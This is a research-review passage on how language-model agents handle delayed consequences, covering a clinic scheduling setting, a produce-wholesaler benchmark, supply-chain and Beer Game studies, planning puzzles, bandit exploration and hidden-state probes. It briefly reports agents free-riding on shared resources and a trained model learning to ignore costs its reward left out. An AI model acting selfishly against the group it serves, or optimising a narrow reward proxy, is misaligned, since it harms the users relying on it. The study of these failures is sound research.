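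A third setting, a clinic with a full calendar, comes closer to showing a gap between recognizing a problem and acting on it. Urgent patients called several times, and each call revealed more of the facts that showed how urgent their case was. In 57% of the cases where Opus 5's team missed such a patient, the agent handling the case already had all the facts and still did not make a same-day booking. Instructions to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from any caller and finish the booking before ending the call raised success across the clinic scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator, a single agent serving everyone, reached 84.3% without those instructions, so using one agent for everyone is not always the best arrangement.

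Unlike an individual agent, a coordinator doesn't have to guess what other agents will do, sees every request, and works for all the users. It can therefore do better without looking any further ahead. In the energy-reserve study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a planner preserved a reserve that equally patient but selfish users drained. A coordinator's remaining mistakes are more informative about its planning, because it has no other agents to misjudge. Sonnet 5's coordinator still lost two-thirds of the possible value. Some of this loss may come from misreading priorities, which the users conveyed only through deadlines and consequences, but some probably comes from poor planning.

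### Beliefs, objectives and foresight

The clearest evidence that beliefs about other agents matter comes from GovSim, where statements about trust changed how well groups preserved the same lake. The crowded server is a related failure, but different numbers may have helped there by breaking the symmetry between agents, without improving their predictions. Objectives better explain o1-mini's free-riding and the difference between the selfish and collective programs, because in both cases a model that understood its situation perfectly could have behaved the same way.

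Foresight remains largely untested. The balls experiment and the public goods game have no resource that regrows, while the GovSim and common-pool results depend on both foresight and expectations. Agents clearly failed to anticipate a change only in the case of the recovered server, where they had no description of what could happen. A better test would give one agent sole control of a resource and enough information to predict a loss that comes long after the decision.

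## Business simulations in which costs arrive weeks later

In most business simulations, one agent runs the whole firm, so it has no greedy partners to fear. It can still lose money by neglecting delayed costs. A wholesaler that runs out of tomatoes loses a few sales today, but it may also lose much of a restaurant's business over the following month.

In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) built a simulated wholesaler called SMB Bench to test how agents handle delayed costs. All three work at Oro AI, the San Francisco company that publishes the benchmark.

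### Ninety days at a buying desk

The agent spends 90 days buying fruit and vegetables for a business that sells 18 to 20 perishable products to walk-in shoppers and to six restaurants and caterers with accounts. Each morning, the agent can search the firm's records, compare suppliers' quotes, place orders and write in a notebook. The simulator then plays out the day. The score is the change in the value of the business over the quarter, including a deduction for customers whose orders have shrunk by the last day. This deduction prevents an agent from gaining by neglecting customers just before the end.

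In two-thirds of the tasks, accounts order less in the weeks after short deliveries. An account whose deliveries fall 10% short for three weeks eventually orders two-thirds less. The agent can prevent this by switching on cover for an account, which makes the simulator buy that account's missing goods at a local market at 6 a.m. for about 2.54 times the wholesale price.

On any single day, cover costs the wholesaler more than delivering short. Suppose a case costs $10 wholesale and a restaurant pays $13 for it. Buying the case locally for $25.40 loses the wholesaler $12.40, while leaving the order one case short costs only 65 cents in compensation. If the restaurant orders ten cases a day and would regularly get nine without cover, cover costs $11.75 a day more than short deliveries. But after three weeks of short deliveries, the restaurant would be ordering nearly seven fewer cases a day,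 which would have earned the wholesaler about $20 a day. An agent that compares only today's costs will leave cover off, but early in the quarter, an agent that looks further ahead and expects short deliveries to reduce orders will turn it on.

Each of the six simulated businesses has three versions. Customers do not react to short deliveries in a normal quarter, but they do in a customer-loss quarter. In a supplier-shock quarter, customers also react, and the cheapest supplier becomes unreliable from day 21. The agent sees the same information on the first morning in all three versions, so it must either learn from later events whether customers react or fill orders in full from the start as a precaution. Bansal and colleagues can also replay a run up to any morning to find out what a different decision would have earned.

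The benchmark contains 18 tasks, chosen from 42 candidates. A task qualified only if ignoring its delayed effect cost a buyer at least 0.25% of normal revenue in at least four of the six businesses. The benchmark therefore measures how agents handle delayed costs that matter, but it provides little evidence of how often real firms face them.

### Scores in normal and changed quarters

Sixteen models completed 859 runs. The main comparison is with a fixed buying rule that uses no notes and orders enough to cover recent demand plus a small buffer. The rule earned an average of $6,412 a quarter, and only three models earned more. A scripted expert that follows wholesalers' usual practice and covers every account from the first day earned $10,795, and a program with perfect foresight earned $16,923.

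| Buyer | All quarters | Normal quarters | Changed quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $7,749 | $10,145 | $6,551 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $7,703 | $9,346 | $6,881 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $7,275 | $12,545 | $4,640 |
| Fixed buying rule | $6,412 | $10,051 | $4,592 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $5,404 | $10,331 | $2,941 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $907 | $9,401 | −$3,340 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −$3,036 | $7,745 | −$8,426 |
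| GPT-6 Luna | −$8,667 | −$117 | −$12,942 |

The models' results differ much more in the changed quarters, which combine customer loss and supplier shock, than in the normal ones. Claude Opus 5.5 earned almost as much as the fixed rule when customers did not react, but earned about $12,700 less in the changed quarters. The fixed rule, which cannot learn, earned only about $5,500 less. Opus was a competent buyer without the delayed effects, so most of its shortfall against the rule comes from how it handled them.

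### From noticing a problem to acting on it

Bansal and colleagues examined the written records of nine of the models in more detail. These models completed 323 quarters in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of them (21%), the agent wrote in its notes or reasoning that orders were falling because of its own short deliveries. In 12 of those 69 (4% of all 323), it also extended cover to all six accounts within three mornings of writing this.

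The larger drop comes at the first step, because in 254 quarters the agent never made the connection in writing. Some of these agents had covered their customers from the start, so they had no falling orders to explain. Counting their quarters as failures would make the agents look worse than they were. Of the 69 runs in which the agent made the connection, about one in six led to full protection within the three days.

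Two models show why noticing the link and acting on it need to be separated. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 saw orders shrinking on day 33 and blamed outside demand. It recorded the link to short deliveries only on day 71, more than five weeks later, and switched on cover the same day. Grok 4.7 made the connection in 26 runs but never acted on it within three days, even as orders from unprotected accounts fell by more than 80%. In other runs, Grok wrote that it had no evidence of customers reacting and would leave cover off until it saw some. On the last day of one such quarter, its notes still listed customers' sensitivity as unverified, although their orders had collapsed.

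#### Forecasts that the agents did not follow

The same gap appears in ordinary restocking. Bansal and colleagues found 136 cases in which an agent wrote a numerical forecast of demand for a product. In 107 (79%), the agent stocked less than 60% of its own forecast. In one run, GPT-6 Astra noted that broccoli had been out of stock for seven consecutive days and planned a modest increase. It kept ordering far less than suppliers offered, and broccoli was out of stock on nine of the next ten days.

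An agent may have good reasons to stock less than it predicts it could sell, so the researchers tested whether larger orders would have improved results. They took 50 cases in which Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had written, after serious shortages, that it should stock more. The agents raised their orders in only eight. When the researchers replayed the quarters with the orders the agents had noted, the result improved by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales, a large gain in a business where a competent buyer keeps about 3% of sales as profit.

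Impatience is an unlikely explanation for these cases. Suppliers deliver within a few days, so most of the benefit of restocking broccoli comes within the week. An agent would have to discount the future extremely steeply to give that up, and it would then have little reason to buy any stock. Either the agents did not carry out a plan they believed in, or they held another belief that gave them a reason not to.

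### Did the delayed penalty change what agents did?

An agent may switch on cover in week six because it has noticed customers leaving, or because it has become more cautious. To distinguish these explanations, Bansal and colleagues compared the rise in cover from day 14 to day 88 in customer-loss quarters with the rise in normal quarters of the same businesses. The table gives the average share of account orders under cover, and how much more it rose in customer-loss quarters.

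| Model | Customer-loss quarters | Normal quarters | Extra rise, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 0 (0 to 0) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% → 96% | 78% → 83% | −2.4 (−9.7 to 4.2) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52% → 61% | 53% → 55% | 6.8 (−2.8 to 17.9) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 30% → 55% | 20% → 25% | 20.2 (−3.8 to 44.2) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23% → 37% | 13% → 39% | −12.4 (−34.8 to 9.8) |
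| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% → 12% | 6% → 8% | 9.6 (−3.0 to 26.3) |
| Grok 4.7 | 4% → 2% | 5% → 5% | −1.9 (−6.9 to 3.0) |

None of the 15 models in this comparison had an interval entirely above zero, so none reliably responded to the penalty after day 14. Claude Fable 5.1's cover rose in customer-loss quarters, but it rose even more in normal quarters, when there was no customer loss to learn from. Without the normal quarters for comparison, the first increase would have looked like learning.

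The test can't detect adaptation in models that were already protecting nearly everyone on day 14. Gemini 4 Carbon had no room to improve. GPT-6 Astra had little, and by then its cover was 16 points higher in customer-loss quarters than in normal ones. The two kinds of quarter look the same on the first morning, so this difference must reflect either early learning or chance. The clearest case of learning in a single run also falls outside the test's window. In that run, Gemini 4 Argon covered two accounts on day 2. On day 10, it found that these two were ordering as much as before while the other four had cut their orders by almost half, and it covered all four that morning.

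Early cover is also hard to reconcile with short-termism, because an agent that pays for it before any customer has reacted accepts a sure cost now to avoid a possible loss later. Models such as Grok 4.7 had almost no cover and therefore had room to add more, so their failure to respond is much stronger evidence of short-termism. Claude Fable 5.2 falls between these cases. Its interval includes both a large response and none, because each model had only 18 runs of each kind.

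Agents did respond slightly by another measure. They made a broad change to their cover after the first two days in 20% of quarters in which customers reacted, compared with 11% of normal quarters.

### Caution, cash and forgetting

All nine models bought between 5% and 42% less produce by weight than the fixed rule. An obvious reason would be to avoid waste. Unsold lettuce spoils, older stock sells for less, and money tied up in stock cannot pay for anything else. An agent that keeps its orders small for these reasons is weighing later costs, possibly too heavily, so its reasoning is not short-termist.

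Some evidence supports this reading. In 91 stocking decisions, Astra and Sol had recorded in their notebooks why they were holding back, so they had not forgotten to order. But their caution was usually excessive. Runs that bought less earned less, both between models and among runs of the same model, and in the cases tested by replay, ordering more would have increased earnings. A shortage of cash is a weaker explanation for the best models. In one business, the researchers checked 27 runs by top models, and none ran out of money for cover.

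The simulator also starts a new conversation every morning. The agent sees its notebook again, but it loses anything it worked out the day before and did not save. In counting the 69 written diagnoses, the researchers accepted links that appeared only in the agent's reasoning, so an agent could have diagnosed the problem and forgotten it by the next day.

Forgetting clearly hurt Gemini 4 Argon. The simulator rejects any save over 4,000 bytes, and Argon tended to rewrite its whole notebook at once. It recovered the same day from only 44% of its rejected saves, compared with at least 91% for the other models. In 15 of its 54 runs, it went 40 or more days in a row without saving a note. But forgetting cannot explain the restocking cases, because the plan was in the notebook that the agent read each morning. It also doesn't explain why an agent that had just identified the cause of its falling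 orders ended the day without switching on cover.

### What training an open model changed

Bansal and colleagues then tried to improve Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. In their first attempt, the reward scored single onion orders by their local results. The model's scores on these orders rose, but its profit over 90 days fell, because products share delivery fees, and both cash and unsold lots affect the following days. The reward left out these wider and later costs, so the model learned to ignore them.

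The researchers settled on a method that starts Qwen on a morning between days 60 and 85 of a stronger model's recorded run. Qwen played the rest of each quarter four times, and training reinforced the attempts that earned more than the original run. The researchers also studied the records of four businesses and used them to write instructions, such as covering every account from the first day. They then tested the model with and without training, using the same instructions, on a business it had not seen.

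| On the unseen business, 12 quarters each | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that stockouts hide demand | 84.7% | 85.6% |
| Times it withdrew cover, per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
| Quarters that lost over $10,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Average result | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |

Training made the model steadier without noticeably improving its understanding of stockouts, as one would expect if training mainly helped the model act on its diagnoses. The evidence is indirect, because recognising hidden demand is different from keeping enough stock for customers. The two are more closely connected after long stockouts, when the trained model ordered 18% more of a product than its average for that product, compared with 11% without training. The profit gain of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133 and could easily be due to chance.

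The instructions seem to have mattered at least as much as the training. An earlier version of them told the model to keep cover on unless local prices made it clearly uneconomic. When the researchers put this exception back into the final instructions and tested them on their development business, Qwen again switched cover on and off product by product. Short deliveries rose from under 20 kg a quarter to 456 kg, and a small average profit became a loss of $4,473. Cover loses money on many individual orders, so a model allowed to skip uneconomic purchases will often skip it. This narrow comparison of today's costs, as in the restaurant example, is the part of the study that most resembles ordinary short-sightedness.

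But some of these decisions rest on a wrong belief about customers. In the untrained model's worst test quarter, a customer placed a normal order for onions after an incomplete delivery. The model drew the wrong conclusion from this one order, calculated that cover was not worth its price, and withdrew it 31 times in two days. Its customers then received 441 kg less than they had ordered.

Steady protection did not make the trained model profitable either, because protecting customers pays only if the buyer also orders early enough to make emergency purchases rare. The model spent $11,868 a quarter on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra on the same business. About 90% of the trained model's emergency spending was on goods it could have bought earlier through a normal wholesale offer on credit. It held less than a day's stock on average although deliveries took 1.3 days,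 probably because the researchers had also instructed it to keep stocks of quickly discounted products low.

### When the agent knows what could go wrong

Agents noticed problems much more often in another simulation. *STOCKTAKE*, by Deb and Krishnan (2026) of the company QpiAI, had four models manage stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and takes one, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. Demand, one of the suppliers, freight prices, the port, product quality and the Suez Canal can each go through bad spells that show up only in noisy weekly reports. Before each order, the agent must explain in writing what it thinks is happening.

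Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 correctly identified 84% to 88% of the bad spells, typically within a week. In SMB Bench, by contrast, agents linked falling orders to their own short deliveries in 21% of quarters. The studies differ in too many ways to compare directly, but it probably matters a great deal that Deb and Krishnan's prompt describes what can go wrong, while a buyer in SMB Bench has to discover that customers react at all. The bad spells also occur whatever the agent does, and an agent may find it harder to recognise a problem that it caused itself several weeks earlier.

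Good diagnoses did not ensure good results. Deb and Krishnan set the scale so that a simple rule that uses none of the warning signs scores 0, and a program that calculates the exact odds from the same reports the agent receives scores 1. The four models scored between −0.23 and 0.62. Two did worse than the simple rule, even though they identified problems slightly faster than the other two.

In some of the failures, the models seem to act too little or too late. In runs with long port delays and rising demand, it is a mistake to follow intuition and stop ordering until the port clears, because orders placed during the delay arrive just as it ends. In these runs, between 34% and 43% of the weeks in which a model had correctly identified a problem still ended with empty shelves. However, problems are easiest to notice when they are severe, and by then a three-week sea shipment may come too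 late. Deb and Krishnan acknowledge that severity explains part of this figure.

The two worst models ran out of stock least often in the weeks they had diagnosed correctly. Their records suggest that they spent more on protection than it was worth. This is a poor choice, but it is the opposite of short-termism, because the agent pays too much now to avoid a later loss.

Deb and Krishnan attribute the models' shortfall to how they act on their beliefs, not how they form them, because the reference program gets no observations that the models lack. But the program has the exact probability that each problem will start, continue or end, while the models have only a description in words. The right order depends on how long the port will stay congested as well as whether it is congested now, so poor foresight could still explain part of the apparent gap between diagnosis and action.

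### The Beer Game

Researchers have studied human mistakes with delivery delays since the 1960s, using a simulation called the Beer Game. Four players run a supply chain, one each as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Every week, each player decides how many cases of beer to order from the next one up the chain. Only the retailer sees how much customers order. An order takes a week to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more weeks to arrive. Each week, a case in storage costs 50 cents and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar.

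The usual mistake is to forget about beer that is already on its way. Suppose a retailer is 12 cases short and orders 12 extra. A week later the beer has not arrived, so it orders another 12, and then 12 more the week after. It ends up with 36 extra cases when it needed 12. The wholesaler sees a sudden jump in orders and makes the same mistake on a larger scale. Swings in orders therefore grow further up the supply chain, which is called the bullwhip effect.

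Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, 2026) put copies of a language model in all four roles and compared their costs with those of student teams at Georgia Tech. They also tried showing every agent the current customer demand and limiting how much each agent could spend. The table shows total costs over 20 weeks as a percentage of the student average.

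| Model | No help | Shared demand | Spending limit | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 366% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 221% | 137% | 136% | – |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 49% | 39% | 33% |
| Best model (Qwen) | 23% | 21% | 22% | 20% |

The best configuration's costs were 80% lower than the student average. Nearly all of this gain came from the model, whose costs were 77% lower even without shared demand information or a spending limit. Adding both improved the result by less than three percentage points. They helped Llama 4 Maverick much more, increasing its advantage over the students from 35% to 67%. It is unclear which model did best, because the paper lists it as Qwen-3 4B in the text and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct in the results table.

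The two kinds of help probably correct different faults. Sharing customer demand improves a factory's beliefs, because it no longer has to guess from the distributor's orders what customers are buying. A spending limit adds no information and only prevents the largest orders, so its success with Llama 4 suggests that much of that model's cost came from occasional panic buying. Telling agents how much beer was on its way helped little and often made the swings worse, which would be surprising if agents overlooked this beer only because they lacked the figures.

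#### How strong the human comparison is

The student average overstates a typical team's costs. Long and colleagues excluded one team whose costs reached almost $209,000, and the remaining 11 averaged $3,207. The median team spent only $1,735, but four teams that spent far more pulled up the mean.

Without help, GPT-5 mini spent $2,142 on average, which is a third less than the student mean but more than seven of the 11 teams spent. The best Qwen configuration averaged $652, less than any team. That is 80% below the student mean but only 62% below the median team.

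#### Large differences between identical runs

Long and colleagues also ran each model 30 times in a longer, 25-week game. Qwen without help cost $1,585 on average and $2,847 in its worst run. GPT-5 mini averaged $3,927 and reached $8,644 in one run. Customer demand was the same in every run, and Qwen's orders varied a great deal even when demand stayed at four cases a week. The differences between runs grew over time and towards the factory, as early orders affected later stocks and each agent reacted to the one below it.

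Asking Qwen for each decision 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer did not solve this. Voting should have removed the errors if they were mostly random. Long and colleagues conclude that the models lack a stable way of managing stock. They mention overreacting to unfilled orders and neglecting beer in transit as typical errors.

Training removed much of the instability. The most successful method scored each order by that agent's total costs from that week to the end of the game, so the score included the cost of surpluses that appeared weeks later. Qwen's average cost fell to $952, and the cost of its worst run fell to $1,353. A spending limit without training reduced the average cost by 22% and roughly halved the relative variation between runs.

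Longer-term rewards alone were not enough. When the researchers trained four separate models, each only on its own role and costs, the chain did worse than with no training. The successful version also used each agent's own costs, but one shared model learned from all four roles. The model apparently needed experience of the whole chain to learn how an order in one place causes problems in another.

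### How much of the trouble comes from the delay

A high cost in the Beer Game can come from the delay, from the other players or from poor ordering in general. In *Ripple Effect Protocol*, Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) kept the delay and changed only what the agents, all copies of Claude 3 Haiku, shared with one another. In the standard version, agents exchanged their orders and reasons. When each agent also explained how its order would change if conditions did, total costs fell by 42%, so poor coordination must have caused a large part of the original cost.

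*EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead used only one language-model agent, which played the retailer, while fixed formulas controlled the other three roles. With DeepSeek-V3, costs still varied almost threefold depending on how the agent organised its reasoning. Having several copies of the model discuss each decision produced the lowest costs with DeepSeek-V3 but the highest with GPT-4.1. Agents can evidently lose a lot of money in this simulation even when no partner panics, although they did have to guess how the formulas would respond.

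Models can also order badly when no effects are delayed. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gave older models a task in which goods sell for only one period and unsold stock is then worthless. Most models ordered too close to average demand, as people tend to do, even when the profit margin justified ordering more or less. GPT-4.1 and a small Gemini 2.5 model largely avoided this bias, but both did poorly at preventing the bullwhip effect in the Beer Game. They could handle the basic trade-off, so their trouble in the Beer Game must come from the delays, the other players or the need to plan over many periods.

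Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, varied how long deliveries took. They compared GPT-4o's stock decisions with those of a system that uses a language model only to talk to the manager and standard optimisation software to calculate the orders. The second system's decisions cost 32.1% less overall, and its advantage was significantly larger when deliveries took longer. Giving GPT-4o the exact figures for the problem didn't help, so this older model's main difficulty seems to have been calculating the right order, which is harder when goods take longer to arrive.

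## Planning tasks and model internals: foreseen outcomes that do not guide the choice

An agent that runs a simulated business can lose money because it misreads customers or suppliers. Planning puzzles usually have one player and fixed rules, so a bad move can't come from wrong beliefs about other agents. An agent that gives up a larger later payoff in such a puzzle has failed to foresee it, given it too little weight, or foreseen it and not acted on it.

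### Choosing one step at a time

At each step, a language-model agent usually judges the available moves and makes the most promising one. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this amounts to greedy choice, taking the move with the highest immediate score regardless of where it leads.

Suppose an agent makes two moves, and the first is a choice between A and B. A gives a reward of 3 now and nothing on the second move. B gives 1 now and 10 on the second move. A greedy agent compares 3 with 1 and takes A, for a total of 3. An agent that looks one move further compares 3 + 0 with 1 + 10 and takes B, for a total of 11. With a discount factor of δ, B is worth 1 + 10δ, which is more than 3 whenever δ is above 0.2. An observer who saw the greedy agent take A might conclude that it discounts the future very steeply, when it never considered the second move.

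Wang and colleagues prove that greedy choice can lose any amount this way, since the 10 could be any number. Considering more options doesn't fix the problem. Beam search keeps several of the best-scoring partial plans instead of one. If it keeps only two, it still drops B before reaching the 10 if a third move, C, also has a higher immediate payoff than B. Lookahead can also fail if it stops too soon. In the worst case, an agent that counts only the next two payoffs in a 13-move task misses four large payoffs, each of which arrives one move too late for it to count.

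The proofs apply to any score that leaves out later outcomes, but they don't establish that a language model's judgement leaves them out. A model asked for the best next move can take later moves into account. If its scores fully reflected the long-run results, picking the move with the highest score would be the right choice.

Wang and colleagues therefore also tested the idea on questions an agent answers by following links in a network of facts. To find where a film's director was born, for example, the agent goes from the film to the director and then to the birthplace. The researchers made sure a correct path existed and changed only how the agent chose its links. Their method, FLARE, simulates paths of up to three steps, has a language model score the whole paths, and uses those scores to choose the first step. It then takes that step and plans again.

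| Measure | FLARE | Short lookahead | Beam search | Best single step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell into a trap at the first step | 17.8% | 23.6% | 71.9% | 55.6% |
| Average step of first error | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Recovered after first error | 29.7% | 22.4% | 11.4% | 5.4% |

A trap is a first step that scores best on its own but leads to a poor outcome. When the researchers forced a correct first step, the methods did about equally well, and when they forced a trap, all of the methods failed.

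On the hardest of three question sets, average accuracy rose from 59.8% with single steps to 71.8% with FLARE. In one of the two agent programs, the small Llama 8B reached 73.9% with FLARE, compared with 68.6% for GPT-4o with single steps. The models, all from 2024, could evidently tell good paths from bad ones when they could compare whole paths. The single-step method didn't allow that comparison, so these results are better evidence about the method than about what a model does when left to plan for itself.

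Wang and colleagues' further conclusion, that agents need explicit planning machinery to behave coherently over many steps, seems too strong. In ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out chores, FLARE raised a standard agent's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%. But another agent reached 77.4% without building a search tree. It reasoned before acting and had been trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to repeat behaviour that earned a high reward.

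### Agents with an exact simulator

FLARE runs its simulations automatically, but in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents decide when to simulate. Nine models that can process images had to cross a frozen lake without falling in, navigate a room, move objects with a robot arm, and solve Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Before making a move, an agent could try it in an exact copy of the environment, so the forecasts were always right.

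| Model | Runs in which it used the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

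Access to perfect forecasts helped two models slightly and hurt six. GPT-5's success rate on the frozen lake task rose from 77% to 89%, a clear gain that is not visible in the average. Frequent use of the simulator did not guarantee success, since Llama 4 Maverick used it in almost every run and its performance fell the most.

Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to help classify what went wrong. Agents often got stuck in loops, planned repeatedly without making progress, or misread the simulated result. They also tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess rather than compare several moves. Runs with more simulations succeeded less often, though agents probably also simulate more when a task is going badly.

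When the researchers required agents to simulate each move first, average success fell in every task. This may be partly because simulated moves count toward the turn limit in the published procedure, just as real ones do. An agent that simulates every move would have about half as many turns left for acting.

Forecasts seem to help when the surrounding program decides how to use them. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes systems that propose several moves, simulate each one and choose the move with the best result. One of these, SimuRA, consistently improved success at web browsing. The agents in Qian and colleagues' study had better forecasts than such systems usually do, but had to decide for themselves when to request one and how to use it. Giving little weight to later outcomes is unlikely to explain their failures, because their score depended only on whether they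 eventually reached the goal.

### Written lookahead with little effect on the move

Reasoning models often write out possible futures before they choose. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these futures affect the choice. In the study, 27 models played four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. The game has an opponent, so it isn't a pure single-agent task, but the models' written reasoning shows which replies they expected.

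For the models whose full reasoning was available, the researchers used GPT-5 to turn the reasoning into a tree of moves and replies. They then compared two formulas for predicting the model's actual move. The first used the whole tree, and the second used only the board immediately after each candidate move. The second formula predicted better for all 13 models with enough data, including DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B. When the researchers combined the formulas, the best-fitting weight on deeper positions was close to zero for every model.

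That weight has a different meaning from a discount factor, though it looks like one. Losing in three moves is as bad as losing in one, so even an impatient player has little reason to ignore the deeper positions. Chen and colleagues mention that a player might still ignore them if it can't predict them reliably, in which case the behaviour would be sensible.

They also edited the reasoning of three models and had them choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate effects reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Also restoring the deeper lookahead changed the rate by at most another 2.1 percentage points. This is fairly strong evidence that the final choice did not need the deeper passages. But they could still have influenced it indirectly, because a paragraph about the move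 may contain a conclusion the model reached by looking further ahead.

### Failing to explore

Much of the evidence for the knowing-doing gap comes from bandit tasks, which are repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied and colleagues gave Gemma 2 models ten buttons and 50 presses. With written reasoning, the 2-billion-parameter model tried four buttons on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 6.5. After that, they mostly stuck with the best button they had found. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons.

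To test the gap, the researchers had the 27-billion-parameter model score each button by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its average payoff so far, then press the button with the highest score. Even when the model calculated the scores correctly, it pressed the best button it had already tried more often than the highest-scoring one (58% against 21%). As the researchers define them, these two buttons differ only when an untried button has the highest score, so the model was failing to explore even when it had correctly calculated that it should.

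#### Exploration and delayed effects

Failing to explore can be short-termist. Suppose one button always pays 5, and a second has a 30% chance of always paying 10 and a 70% chance of always paying 2. The second pays 4.4 on average, so an agent with one press left should choose the first. With six presses left, pressing the first button every time yields 30, while trying the second and switching to the first if it pays 2 yields 36.9 on average. Even an agent with a discount factor of 0.3 should then try the second button.

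But an agent that neglects the unknown button may still account for delayed effects like those in the lake. Pressing a button doesn't change the rewards any button will give later, whereas taking a fish leaves fewer to reproduce. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) explains that bandits are useful for isolating exploration because they have no changing states. An agent could forecast a fish stock perfectly without appreciating the value of new information, and one that explores every button could still overfish the lake.

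Varying the number of remaining choices gives a more direct test of whether an agent takes the future into account. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes one such test from psychology, the horizon task. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, and the participant then gets either one free choice or six. An agent that explores to improve its later payoffs should explore more when it has six.

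Exploration also requires planning when some steps reveal more than others. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) tests a program on 756 games with hidden information. The program always had the exact odds, but it solved 97.5% of the games when it looked ahead to choose informative steps and 56.2% when it chose steps at random.

The Gemma results suggest poor exploration more than an inability to use what the model had learned. When the researchers made the agent try every button first, the 27-billion-parameter model performed almost as well as the standard algorithm. *Exploration with Foundation Models* also reports that models often settle on an inferior option early unless the prompt tells them to explore.

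*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that the gap may also arise because models know the right strategy but can't make the random choices it requires. This can't explain the Gemma result, because choosing the highest score involves no randomness. *PaperGuide* (2026) gave a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, a version of the same test with three options. The model identified the best option in only 13.7% of steps, well below the third expected from random guessing, and acted on 41.6% of those correct answers.

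These models are small and old. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) cites research in which models with a thinking mode explored more like people in simple bandit tasks but still struggled to explore deliberately in more complex settings.

#### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning. Both then lost less reward to poor choices, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried 12% more of the buttons. Adding a one-point reward for each untried button increased the share tried from 50% to 70%. That bonus rewards exploration immediately, so a model can respond to it without learning to value later information.

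A model that scores better after training does not necessarily explore better. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) examines trained models' choices and describes a bias towards options already known to be good.

Schmied and colleagues also trained the 2-billion-parameter model on tic-tac-toe, where each move does change what is possible later. Its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, and it learned to draw against a near-perfect one. Training can improve play when moves have delayed effects, but it's unclear from this experiment whether the model got better at forecasting or at using its forecasts.

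When a model can write down the right procedure but doesn't follow it (the knowing-doing gap), *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends having a program carry out the procedure instead.

### Reading the value of an action from hidden states

Researchers can look for a forecast in a model's hidden state as well as in its written reasoning. The hidden state is the thousands of numbers the model produces at each layer as it processes a prompt. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers. Researchers choose the weights by fitting the sum to a quantity they already know, then test the probe on new cases. If the probe is accurate on those cases, the hidden state contains enough information to estimate the quantity with a weighted sum.

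Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, applied this to action values, meaning how well things are likely to go after a given move. In their first task, an agent had 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 by 5 grid with hidden obstacles. The agent could see only the neighbouring cells, but the prompt listed everything it had seen so far. A move's value depended on the shortest remaining route to the goal, based on what the agent had seen.

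The second task used WebShop, a simulated online shop where the reward depends on how well a purchase matches the customer's request. The researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product by having the model continue from that point 40 times and averaging the rewards.

| Model | Grid: probe right, model wrong | Grid: model right, probe wrong | Shopping: probe right, model wrong | Shopping: model right, probe wrong |
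|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 39.8% | 9.5% |

In 34% to 58% of grid states and 40% to 44% of shopping states, the model preferred a worse action although the probe could identify the better one from the model's hidden state. The probe also worked when a known obstacle made a detour necessary, so it wasn't just choosing the move that pointed towards the goal. Luo and colleagues conclude that models can represent the value of an action without reliably using it.

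#### Why readable information may go unused

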